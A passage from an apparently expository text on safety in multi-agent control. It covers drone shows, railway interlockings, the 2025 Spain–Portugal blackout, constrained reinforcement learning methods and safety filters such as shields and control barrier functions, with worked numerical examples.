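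The show's layout was also rotated by 7°, which brought the geofence too close to the audience. At 100 m from the centre of rotation, a 7° error moves a point by about 12 m. The operator, Sky Elements, had set the fence to 5 m instead of its usual 1 m, which reduced the safety area further. Each drone was therefore "ready" as a machine, but that status did not establish that the fleet had a safe plan.

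The pilot let the remaining drones finish, judging this safer than pausing the show and bringing them back across one another's paths. A warehouse robot can stop where it is, but a hovering drone still uses its battery and may be in another drone's way. When investigators wrote the preliminary report, they had recovered or accounted for about 48 affected drones, nearly a tenth of the fleet. The report does not mention a learned controller. Sky Elements proposed spending more time on site and having a second person confirm each step before launch. The FAA later suspended a pilot's licence over the show.

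### One train per section

Railways divide the track into sections and normally allow only one train in each. Drivers cannot keep trains apart by sight, because steel wheels have little grip on steel rails and trains therefore brake slowly. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1,400 m to stop, often much further than its driver can see.

An interlocking, the safety logic that controls signals and points (the movable rails at a junction), enforces the limit. Before it clears a route, it checks that

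- every section of the route is free,
- all the points are locked in the right position, and
- no conflicting route is set.

If any of these conditions is false, the signal stays red. Many railways detect whether a section is free by passing a small current through the rails to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops, and the interlocking treats the section as occupied. A power cut or a broken wire has the same effect, so most failures stop trains instead of letting them through.

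Modern systems also send each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a stated point. A computer on the train calculates the highest speed v from which it can still stop within the remaining distance d:

v = √(2ad)

A train that has 500 m left to stop and brakes at 0.7 m/s² can travel at up to 26.5 m/s, or about 95 km/h. If the driver goes faster, the computer applies the brakes. Ocado's robots work in much the same way when they receive clearance for one portion of a route.

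The logic depends on accurate information about where trains are. In December 1988, a technician rewiring a signal near Clapham Junction in London left an old wire connected at one end. The loose end touched its former terminal and fed current to a relay that should have lost power when a train occupied the track. The signal therefore failed to turn red behind a stationary train, and the next train ran into the stationary one, killing 35 people. An independent check of the wiring could have found the fault, but nobody made one.

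A learned policy can help railways reschedule trains after a delay. Suppose an express is ten minutes late and the policy proposes sending a freight train through the junction first. The policy can only request the route, and the interlocking checks that request as it would a human dispatcher's. It refuses the request if the express is already in a section that the freight train needs. A poor policy can cause long delays, but it cannot put two trains in one section as long as the interlocking and its sensors work.

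A train rescheduling policy can cause a deadlock even when the interlocking checks every route. If trains enter a single-track line from both ends and fill all the places where they could pass, each section holds one train, every signal is correctly red, and nothing moves. The interlocking approves routes one at a time and may clear each of the moves that lead to the deadlock, so the policy needs a separate check for deadlocks.

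### Voltage, frequency and the loss of one component

A power grid has to keep frequency and voltage within narrow bands. Europe's grid runs at 50 cycles per second (Hz). If consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls throughout the connected system. If it falls too far, automatic equipment restores the balance by disconnecting customers, which is called load shedding.

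Voltage varies from place to place. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV. Controllers influence voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltages tend to rise at those times. The voltage limits are coupled constraints because the voltage at one substation depends on the behaviour of many generators and customers around it.

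Operators must also run the grid so that it survives the loss of any one component, a requirement known as the N-1 rule. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 500 MW, carry 1,200 MW between two regions. Each carries 400 MW, so none is overloaded. But if one fails, the other two must carry 600 MW each, and they may disconnect as well. The rule therefore allows the operator to send at most 1,000 MW, even while all three lines are working.

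### How overvoltage spread through Spain

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. According to Digital Substation, both countries lost their entire load, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the official findings of a panel of 49 experts in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage and found that a combination of causes led to it.

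In the half hour before, power flows had oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports from Spain to France and switching on more lines. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded, and voltages rose. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltages, but operators had disconnected some of them when voltages dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand.

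Spain's solar and wind plants could not compensate, because they ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to output:

Q = kP

If k is 0.2, a plant that produces 500 MW absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power. When it cuts its output to zero, it stops absorbing reactive power, even if the voltage is already too high. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW just after 12:32, as voltages began to climb. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than required and faced no financial penalty for this.

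Then generators began to disconnect. The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E, except for the last step, which comes from *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
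| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of solar and wind starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |

Each disconnection protected equipment from high voltage but removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for the plants that remained. Suppose several identical plants disconnect at 435, 436, 437 kV and so on, and each loss raises the voltage by 2 kV. When the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV. The next two plants then disconnect, and the rest soon follow. If each loss raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, the cascade would stop after the first plant.

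Spain's rules left little margin for such a rise. They allowed grid voltages of up to 435 kV, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore disconnect while the grid voltage was still legal. Some plants disconnected even earlier. According to Power Magazine, the panel found some protective relays set below the required thresholds and others that acted without the delay needed to let a brief peak pass. Gouverneur reports that the Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, which is within even the stricter European limit.

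The loss of 355 MW was not exceptional for a national grid, as a single large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW. The N-1 rule protects less well against failures with a common cause, and here rising voltage threatened many plants at once. Load shedding could not help much either, because engineers had designed it for falling frequency and because cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that more spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

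The official incident classification, which the legal blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces from the final report, counts only overvoltages that last more than 30 seconds. Spanish voltages were more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, so by this measure Spain had no voltage violation before the collapse. The definition is reasonable for collecting statistics on ordinary disturbances, but a controller scored with it would have received a perfect mark for voltage until the blackout.

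None of the causes in the panel's summary involves a learned controller. The panel's recommendations include automatic switching of shunt reactors, an upper voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain, checks of relay settings, and having plants adjust reactive power according to the voltage instead of their own output.

### Learned voltage control on local networks

Reinforcement learning researchers were already working on a smaller version of this problem before the blackout. Rooftop solar panels can push voltages too high on the distribution networks that supply homes, and the inverters that connect the panels to the network can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. A network may have too many inverters for one central controller to manage easily, which makes them a natural case for multi-agent control.

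*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned voltage control into a public benchmark with simulated networks of 33, 141 and 322 connection points. Each agent controls the reactive power of one solar installation and observes only its part of the network. The aim is to keep every voltage within 5% of its nominal value while wasting little energy. The benchmark penalizes voltage violations in the reward, so the limit is a soft constraint.

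One of its main measures is the share of time steps in which all voltages are within the band. The agents act every three minutes, or 480 times a day, so a score of 95% would mean that at least one voltage was outside the band in 24 steps a day, a total of 72 minutes. The score also counts a small deviation at one house the same as a large one across the whole network. An engineer would want to know how far the voltage went outside the band and for how long, because protective relays respond to both.

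Such a policy acts only once every three minutes, which limits what it could do in an emergency. In Spain, only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism with the rest of Europe, so the policy would most likely have made no decision in that time. It could still help beforehand by choosing settings that leave more reactive power in reserve. The inverters would have to respond to a sudden voltage rise through fast local control, without waiting for the policy's next instruction.

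## Reinforcement learning with constraints: what is optimised and what is guaranteed

For both the voltage benchmark and the factory robots, safety is a penalty inside the reward, so a policy can trade it for performance. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a separate limit on violations, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. In most of these methods, the limit applies to the average violation over many episodes, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes end in a crash.

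### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that gains 1 point per trip but leads to a collision once in 200 trips. If a collision costs p points, the shortcut changes the average score per trip by

1 − p/200.

With a penalty of 50 points, the robot still gains an average of 0.75 points per trip, and the shortcut remains worth taking at any penalty below 200. If the collision happens only once in 10,000 trips, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 points. In general, it must exceed the gain divided by the probability of a collision. The designer would therefore need to know how dangerous every shortcut is, including those the algorithm has not yet found.

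A very large collision penalty can make staying parked the best policy, because no trip is entirely free of risk. Suppose the penalty is a million points, an ordinary delivery earns 1 point, and one trip in 500,000 ends in a collision. The average score for a delivery is then 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for staying parked.

Zhang, So and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025). They trained three simulated robots to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, and varied the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.02, the robots left one robot behind, which kept the penalty low. With a weight of 0.5, they ignored the goals and only avoided collisions. No weight worked well on all the tasks in the study.

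### Separating cost from reward

The usual model for a safety limit is a constrained Markov game. It adds two things to an ordinary Markov game: a cost c, such as 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. Training then looks for the joint policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ contains the actions of all the agents, and γ is the discount factor. Each agent may have its own cost and limit, or the team may share a single cost and limit.

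In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) let each agent's cost depend on the state and that agent's own action. Other agents' actions affect that cost only by changing later states. For example, a car that runs a red light may hit nobody but disrupt traffic, endangering others a little later.

With this model, the designer can state the limit in collisions per episode instead of guessing how many points a collision is worth. But the highest-scoring policy often causes as many collisions as the limit allows. Suppose the limit in the shortcut example is 0.001 collisions per trip. Always taking the shortcut would cause 0.005, five times the limit. The best policy is to take it at random on one trip in five, which causes exactly 0.001. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the general result that, under such constraints, the best policy may have to choose between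 actions at random.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. It combines reward and cost into one function,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and measure its average cost.
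2. Improve the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using r − λc as the reward.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(C(π) − d), or by zero if the result is negative. The number η sets how fast λ changes.

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

In the shortcut example, let each episode be one trip, with d = 0.001, η = 10,000 and λ = 5 at the start. Suppose the algorithm always finds the best policy for the current λ. At first that policy always takes the shortcut, which exceeds the limit by 0.004, so λ rises by 40 in each round. After five rounds λ reaches 205 and the policy switches to the long way round. With no collisions, λ falls by 10 to 195, and the shortcut becomes the better choice again. Training then repeats a cycle of one round on the shortcut and four on the long way round.

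The penalty settles around 200, a value the designer would otherwise have had to guess. The average over the whole cycle is exactly 0.001 collisions per trip, but no single policy in the cycle has that average. The policy never collides in four rounds out of five, and exceeds the limit fivefold in the fifth. Real policies change more gradually, but the final policy can still depend on when training stops.

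Kushwaha and colleagues add that if the initial penalty weight is too low, the agents violate the limit while they learn, and if it is too high, they learn slowly. For small problems with a finite number of states and actions, there is a proof that the right weight leads to the best permitted policy, but neural networks do not satisfy the conditions of that proof.

### Why agents update in turn

With several agents, policy changes that are each an improvement and safe on their own can be dangerous together. Suppose two robots are waiting on either side of a doorway. The team scores 0 if both wait, 1 if one goes and −10 if both go. Each robot calculates that going would raise the score by 1 if the other waits. If both change their policies at the same time, they collide. If robot A changes first, robot B can take A's new policy into account. Going would then lower the team's score from 1 to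 −10, so B keeps waiting.

Gu and colleagues base two algorithms on this idea. Both rely on an identity that splits the gain from a joint action into gains calculated in turn:

A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂)

The advantage A measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would do. If both robots go, the first term is 1 and the second is −11, which gives the correct total of −10. The algorithms draw a new random order of agents for each round of updates.

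Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) also limits how far each agent may change its policy in one update. An agent's own cost can rise because other agents have changed, and the paper bounds this effect:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × (total change in all agents' policies)

The predicted change is the part due to the agent's own new policy. If every agent's policy changes little enough, no agent's cost can exceed its limit. The resulting theorem guarantees that after every update, the expected reward is at least as high as before and all expected costs are within their limits.

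The theorem assumes that the first policy already satisfies the limits, that the algorithm uses exact advantages, and that it measures each policy's largest change in any state. In the experiments, however, training started from unsafe policies, the algorithm estimated advantages from samples, and it measured the average change over the states that the agents visited.

The gap is large. The factor ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent is 0.1 below its limit, the combined change in all the agents' policies can be at most 0.0000025. In the walking tasks, MACPO allowed each agent an average change of 0.0065, about 2,600 times as much.

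Larger steps weaken the guarantee. Kushwaha and colleagues give the bound for constrained policy optimisation, the single-agent method that MACPO extends. After an update, the cost may exceed its limit by up to

√(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where δ is the permitted average change and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.0065, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this comes to about 1,130. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. In practice MACPO also shortens each step until the estimated cost is acceptable, and takes a step that only lowers the cost if it has exceeded the limit. These are sensible precautions, but they depend on the estimates.

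The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses a Lagrange multiplier instead. It is simpler and faster because it avoids the second derivatives that MACPO needs. Gu and colleagues present the guarantee as covering both algorithms, but Zheng and colleagues point out that taking a few approximate gradient steps on a Lagrangian does not provide that guarantee.

### The 2021 experiments

There was no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning, so Gu and colleagues built two from existing robot simulators. In one, several agents share a single simulated body, such as a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged "cheetah", and each controls some of the joints. The ant incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it is within 1.8 m of a corridor wall or topples over. The cheetah incurs a cost when it is within 9 m of a moving bomb. In the other benchmark, agents control the joints of robot arms, for example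 to put a peg into a hole without touching a forbidden area.

The limits for MACPO were 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer body of linked ants, 5 for the cheetah and 30 for the peg task. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps in the walking tasks and 2,000 in the arm tasks.

Over five training runs per method, the costs of both new algorithms fell to about zero, while three unconstrained algorithms kept violating the limits. MACPO's cost fell steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training but usually earned more reward, and on the ant tasks it earned more than its unconstrained version. Neither earned more reward than HAPPO, the best of the unconstrained algorithms, on any task.

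These early results were useful, but most of the agents were parts of one body, so the tasks included few of the collisions between separate robots that matter in a warehouse.

Zhang and colleagues later found that the official code for MAPPO-Lagrangian changed the multiplier so slowly that the penalty was, in effect, nearly fixed at its starting value. In their tests, a starting value of 1 generally led to frequent violations, and a value of 5 kept the agents safe but made them much worse at the task.

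### Collisions within the limit

Suppose an algorithm works perfectly and the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode. A policy that collides once in 200 episodes averages 0.005, half the limit, so it is feasible. An operator who runs 10,000 episodes a month should expect 50 collisions from it, each of which would violate a hard constraint.

Discounting can hide even more, because it gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a policy that collided at that step in every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.01. Designers can avoid this by summing costs without a discount, as Zheng and colleagues do for their shared constraint.

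Researchers use the word "safe" for guarantees of very different strength:

| Guarantee | Condition | What it permits in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Expected collisions per episode ≤ 0.01 | About 100 collisions |
| With high probability | Probability of any collision in an episode ≤ 0.01 | About 100 episodes with one or more collisions |
| At every step | No collision at any step | None, while the assumptions hold |

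Limiting the average cost is the same as limiting the probability of a violation if an episode ends at its first collision. The two differ when the cost counts how long a violation lasts. Suppose policy A brings robots too close together in one episode in 100, for ten steps, while policy B does so in one episode in ten, for one step. Both average 0.1 steps per episode, but A's violations are rarer and longer. Some methods therefore limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost in the worst few per cent of episodes. For the worst 1%, it is ten steps for A and one for B.

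Learning to guarantee a limit at every step is much harder, because the limit must hold whatever random events occur. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce such limits outside the learning algorithm, for example with a safety filter.

### Safety while the policy is learning

Most theoretical results apply only to the policy at the end of training. The basic Lagrangian method, for instance, does not guarantee that policies respect the limit during training. MACPO's theorem is stronger because it covers every update, but it still limits only averages. Training in one of the tasks by Zheng and colleagues took 15 million steps, or 30,000 episodes of 500 steps. A learner that kept to an average limit of 0.01 collisions per episode throughout that training could have 300 collisions.

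On real robots, even the first of those collisions may be unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues list learning without any violations as an open problem. Existing approaches either need prior knowledge, such as a reliable model of the machine or a safe policy to start from, or explore so cautiously that learning becomes very slow.

Rare collisions are also hard to measure during training. Gu and colleagues used 16,000 steps per update, which is 16 full episodes in the walking tasks. If a policy collides once in 200 episodes, about 92% of such batches contain no collision. After one of these batches, a Lagrangian method with a limit of 0.01 collisions per episode would lower its penalty. When a collision does occur, the batch average jumps to 0.0625, more than six times the limit, and the penalty rises sharply, even though the policy may not have changed.

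### Agents that change and see only part of the state

Each agent's safety also depends on the other agents' policies, which are still changing. Suppose robot A has learned to enter an aisle without slowing down because robot B always waits. If B's next update makes it wait only 90% of the time, A is at risk in one meeting out of ten, even though A's own policy hasn't changed. MACPO's bound accounts for this by adding up the changes in all the policies. But the agents have to share the permitted change, so in a fleet of 100, each gets about a hundredth of it on average.

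The problem goes away when training ends and the policies stay fixed. It can return if an operator retrains some of the robots, or if robots from another supplier start using the same floor.

Agents also see only part of the state. Centralised training gets around this in the simulator, but it becomes impractical for very large networks.

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Lagrangian method that needs no central trainer. Agents form a network, and each learns from the states, actions and rewards of agents within a set number of links. They exchange policy parameters and multipliers only with direct neighbours and estimate those of the other agents. This limited exchange also keeps sensitive data from spreading. The paper tests the method on a simulated wireless network, where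 agents send as much data as possible within individual transmission budgets.

Ignoring distant agents causes an error, which the paper bounds by a multiple of

γ^((κ+1)/κₚ).

κ is the distance, in links, beyond which an agent ignores others when learning, and κₚ is the distance over which policies depend directly on one another. With κₚ = 1 and γ = 0.9, increasing κ by ten links reduces the bound by 65%. With γ = 0.99, it reduces the bound by only 10%, because events far in the future count for more, and distant agents have time to influence those events.

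The method is also not guaranteed to find the best safe policy. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, so Dai and colleagues instead prove convergence to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policies or multipliers bring little improvement. Such a point can still violate the limits slightly, and the tolerance applies to the average violation across agents. With 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, one agent may violate its limit by 1 while all the others meet theirs.

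### Which agent caused the cost?

SafeDiSTL, published by Zheng and colleagues in October 2026, divides a team's shared cost according to each agent's influence. That cost is the worst violation in the episode. If a payload comes 2, then 5, then 3, then 6 cm too close to an obstacle, the algorithm records costs of 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 6. This identifies when the violation reached a new maximum, but once the payload has been 6 cm too close, it can stay there for the rest of the episode at no further cost.

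The transport task had one, two or three obstacles between the payload and its goal. An episode counted as a safe success if the payload arrived and always kept the required clearance of 2 cm. Zheng and colleagues trained each method six times and tested every resulting policy from 500 starting positions per setting. These are the average rates of safe success:

| Obstacles | MAPPO (ignores costs) | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
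|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

SafeDiSTL had the highest success rate in each setting, but even with one obstacle it failed in nearly two thirds of episodes. Some of those failures were safe, as the payload kept its clearance but did not reach the goal. With SafeDiSTL, the payload kept its clearance in 82% of episodes with one obstacle, 55% with two and 17% with three. With three obstacles, MAPPO-Lagrangian did slightly better on clearance, at 21% of episodes.

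The comparison in the table does not isolate the effect of dividing the blame, because the older methods also used a different cost, which counted violations at every step. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested their own cost with equal blame for all the robots. With one obstacle, the better of two such versions reached a safe success rate of only 5.6%, so dividing the blame made a large difference in this task.

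It did not help everywhere. In a traffic task, six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared city centre, which had a limit on the number inside. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as the method that ignored this limit, and the centre was over the limit for only 0.3% as long. One version with equal blame completed 79% as many trips, with the centre over its limit for 0.5% as long. MACPO, which had failed completely in the transport task, never exceeded the limit but completed only 48% as many trips.

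SafeDiSTL does not guarantee that a given episode will be safe, because training limits only the average, across episodes, of each episode's worst violation. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that correcting agents according to their shares of the blame is not the same as directly reducing the shared cost.

### Defining safety as zero violations

Since costs are never negative, a limit of zero on the average cost would rule out all collisions. But the Lagrangian method works badly with such a limit. The multiplier rises with every violation and never falls, because no policy can have an average cost below zero. As it grows, each remaining violation causes a larger change in the policy. Zhang and colleagues observed unstable training when they let the multiplier adapt at a useful speed.

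Their own method, Def-MARL, starts from a different problem. It asks for the lowest total task loss (the negative of reward) under the condition

hᵢ(oᵢ) ≤ 0 for every agent i at every step,

where oᵢ is what agent i observes and hᵢ is positive when that agent is in violation. This is a hard constraint in the sense used here.

To solve the problem, Def-MARL introduces a number z, a target for the task loss. For each target, training looks for the policy that minimises

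max{worst violation, task loss − z}.

The algorithm then has to find the smallest z for which the result is zero or less. Suppose the shortcut has a task loss of 10 and a worst violation of 0.2, while the long route has a task loss of 14 and a worst violation of −0.1, so it always keeps some margin. With z = 12, the shortcut scores 0.2 and the long route scores 2. The shortcut has the lower score, but it is still above zero, so neither route can safely meet a target of 12. With z = 14, the long route scores 0 and meets the condition. The shortcut's score can't fall below 0.2 however low its task loss is, whereas with an ordinary penalty a low enough task loss would outweigh the violation. Training is also more stable because z is subtracted from the task loss rather than used as a multiplier.

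During operation, each agent finds the smallest target that appears safe according to a learned estimate of its own worst future violation. In theory, connected agents should then agree on the largest of these targets. In the tests, the agents performed about as well when each used its own target.

In six simulated tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole run. The most cautious older methods were about as safe but performed the tasks much worse. A policy trained with eight agents also worked with 512, of which 99.5% stayed safe. Even at that rate, two or three of the 512 agents violated the constraint in an average run.

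Zhang and colleagues then tested the method on small quadcopters. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. They succeeded safely from all 16 starting positions, and a group of seven drones succeeded safely from all nine of its starting positions. The researchers compared the method with model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones. One central controller with the same objective never succeeded, because it moved only the drones closest to the goals. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, that controller succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. Separate controllers on each drone, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 10.

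In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving third drone in view without getting too close. Def-MARL and the central controller were both safe in all 16 runs, but the target was out of view for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL and 206 with the central controller. In total, Def-MARL completed 41 flights without a violation, which is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 7% per flight.

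The theoretical safety guarantee holds only if training finds the optimal policy and the exact worst future violation. Neural networks approximate both, so Zhang and colleagues added a safety margin to the estimate of the worst violation. In one simulated task, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without the margin and 100% stayed safe with the largest margin, but the task loss was about a quarter higher. The model also omits sensor noise, disturbances and message delays, so a gust of wind could push a drone into a violation even if training had found the optimal policy.

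## Safety filters that override the learned policy

Constrained training limits average costs, and even Def-MARL depends on how accurately its neural networks estimate danger, so neither can exclude an individual collision. Many designers therefore put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes an action, and the filter uses a model of the machines to check whether that action could lead to a violation. If it could, the machine carries out the nearest safe action instead. With aₚ for the proposal, the filter solves

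minimise ‖a − aₚ‖² over all safe actions a.

A safety filter passes the learned policy's action unchanged if it is safe and overrides it otherwise. A mask on phase changes at traffic signals does the same for a short list of actions, and a car's factory-fitted cruise control can filter a learned speed policy in a similar way. The hard part is deciding which actions are safe.

### Shields

A shield is a filter for a system with finitely many states. Engineers supply a model of what each action can lead to in each state, and a safety rule such as "never collide". They usually write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. A program then computes the states from which the system can obey the rule indefinitely.

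Suppose a robot drives along a row of cells towards a parked one. Its state (d, v) consists of the number of free cells ahead and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it may change its speed by one or keep it, and then it moves that many cells. The program begins with all the states and removes the hopeless ones in rounds:

1. It removes (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), where every action causes a collision at once.
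2. It removes (2, 3). Slowing to 2 avoids a collision in this step but leads to (0, 2), which is already gone.
3. It finds nothing more to remove and stops.

The shield then blocks every action that leads out of the remaining set. At (3, 2), speeding up to 3 would move the robot across its three free cells without a collision, but it would reach (0, 3) too fast to stop. The shield therefore allows the robot only to hold its speed or slow down.

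*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes the calculation behind a shield as a game in which the surroundings move first and the agents reply. The agents win only if they never break the rule. A shield should catch every unsafe action and leave all other actions alone.

The number of states is the main obstacle to shielding a fleet. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations of positions, before counting their speeds. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a single central shield failed with only two agents.

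### Dividing a shield among agents

One remedy is to give each area of the floor its own shield, but robots can then get stuck at the borders. A shield without information about the next area cannot verify that a cell there will be free, so it blocks the move even if the robot in that cell is about to leave.

Xiao and colleagues merge shields when robots come close together and split them when the robots move apart. Each shield looks only a set number of steps ahead, which reduces computing time, but that number must be at least as large as the most steps a robot could need to stop. A one-step check in the example above would have let the robot speed up to 3. If the whole fleet gathers in one place, the shields merge into a single central one and the original problem returns. The system can also learn its model of the surroundings from experience, but then the safety guarantee holds only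 with high probability.

Another remedy is to give each robot its own shield, which lists the actions that robot may take. If the shields do not communicate, every combination of listed actions must be safe. For the two robots on either side of a doorway, the only unsafe combination is for both to go, so at most one list can include "go". If each shield must also keep its robot safe whatever the other robot does, neither list can include "go", and both robots wait for ever.

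In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) base each agent's shield, the filter that overrides its unsafe actions, on contracts between the agents. Each agent has an obligation and may rely on the others to keep theirs. For example, if robot B is obliged to wait until robot A is through a doorway, A's shield can let A go.

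Obligations that rely on one another could be circular, so a program checks the whole contract before training. The obligations together must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent must also have at least one permitted action in the starting state and in every later state that any combination of permitted actions can lead to. The program checks this by repeatedly removing states that fail, as in the single-robot example. The agents then don't need to communicate during a run, provided each can work out its own permitted actions from what it observes. Training tries several certified contracts and favours those that bring more reward, but it changes contract only between episodes, so the safety guarantee still holds.

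In one of six test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until an agent reaches the goal. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to allow for a holder stepping off its plate, so it forbids passing through any door. The contract obliges the holders to stay on their plates, so the runner can cross.

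Ordinary separate shields could not enforce the full safety rule in three of the six tasks. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents with separate shields and came closer to the results of a central shield. But each task had only two or three controlled agents, and the search for contracts was already large. For a small platoon of cars, the program examined 12,001 contracts and certified 22. The guarantee also holds only if the finite model includes everything that can actually happen.

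### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds on a real floor vary continuously, so engineers often replace the table of states with a formula. A control barrier function h is positive when the system is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the rate α is a number that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit it may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, give the formal requirement: in every safe state, at least one action within the machine's power must satisfy the condition.

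Suppose two robots face each other 2 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. Let h be the gap minus 1 m, and let α be 1 per second. Then h = 1 m, and the robots' speeds towards each other may add up to at most αh = 1 m/s. Each robot's policy proposes 0.8 m/s, for a total of 1.6 m/s. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, slows each robot by 0.3 m/s, to 0.5 m/s. That sum is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, compared with 0.6² = 0.36 if only one robot slowed down.

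The filter would not have changed the same proposals at any gap of 2.6 m or more. With the rate α at 0.5, it would start correcting them at 4.2 m, so a lower rate leads to earlier and gentler corrections.

Each robot can calculate both speeds itself, but it needs the other's proposed speed as well as its position. If only one robot complies, their combined speed is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 m/s, which violates the condition. If the first robot keeps making only its half of the correction, the 1 m clearance is gone in about a second.

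A robot can guard against this by assuming the other will behave in the worst possible way. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes both a cooperative filter and a worst-case one. If each robot here assumes the other may drive at up to 0.8 m/s, each may drive at only 0.2 m/s. They then approach each other at 0.4 m/s, although 1 m/s would have been safe, and stop about 1.8 m apart.

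### Robots that cannot change speed at once

The example assumes that a robot can change speed instantly. Real motors and brakes need time to respond, so the simple rule can permit speeds too high for the robots to stop in time.

At a gap of 6 m, for instance, the filter allows a closing speed of 5 m/s. Loaded robots that brake at only 1 m/s² each, or 2 m/s² together, need 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m to stop from that speed, but they have only 5 m before the gap falls below the 1 m limit.

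Since such a robot controls its acceleration, its command affects the gap only through the gap's second derivative. Ahmad and colleagues describe a higher-order barrier function for this case, which applies the condition twice. It first defines

ζ = dh/dt + α₁h

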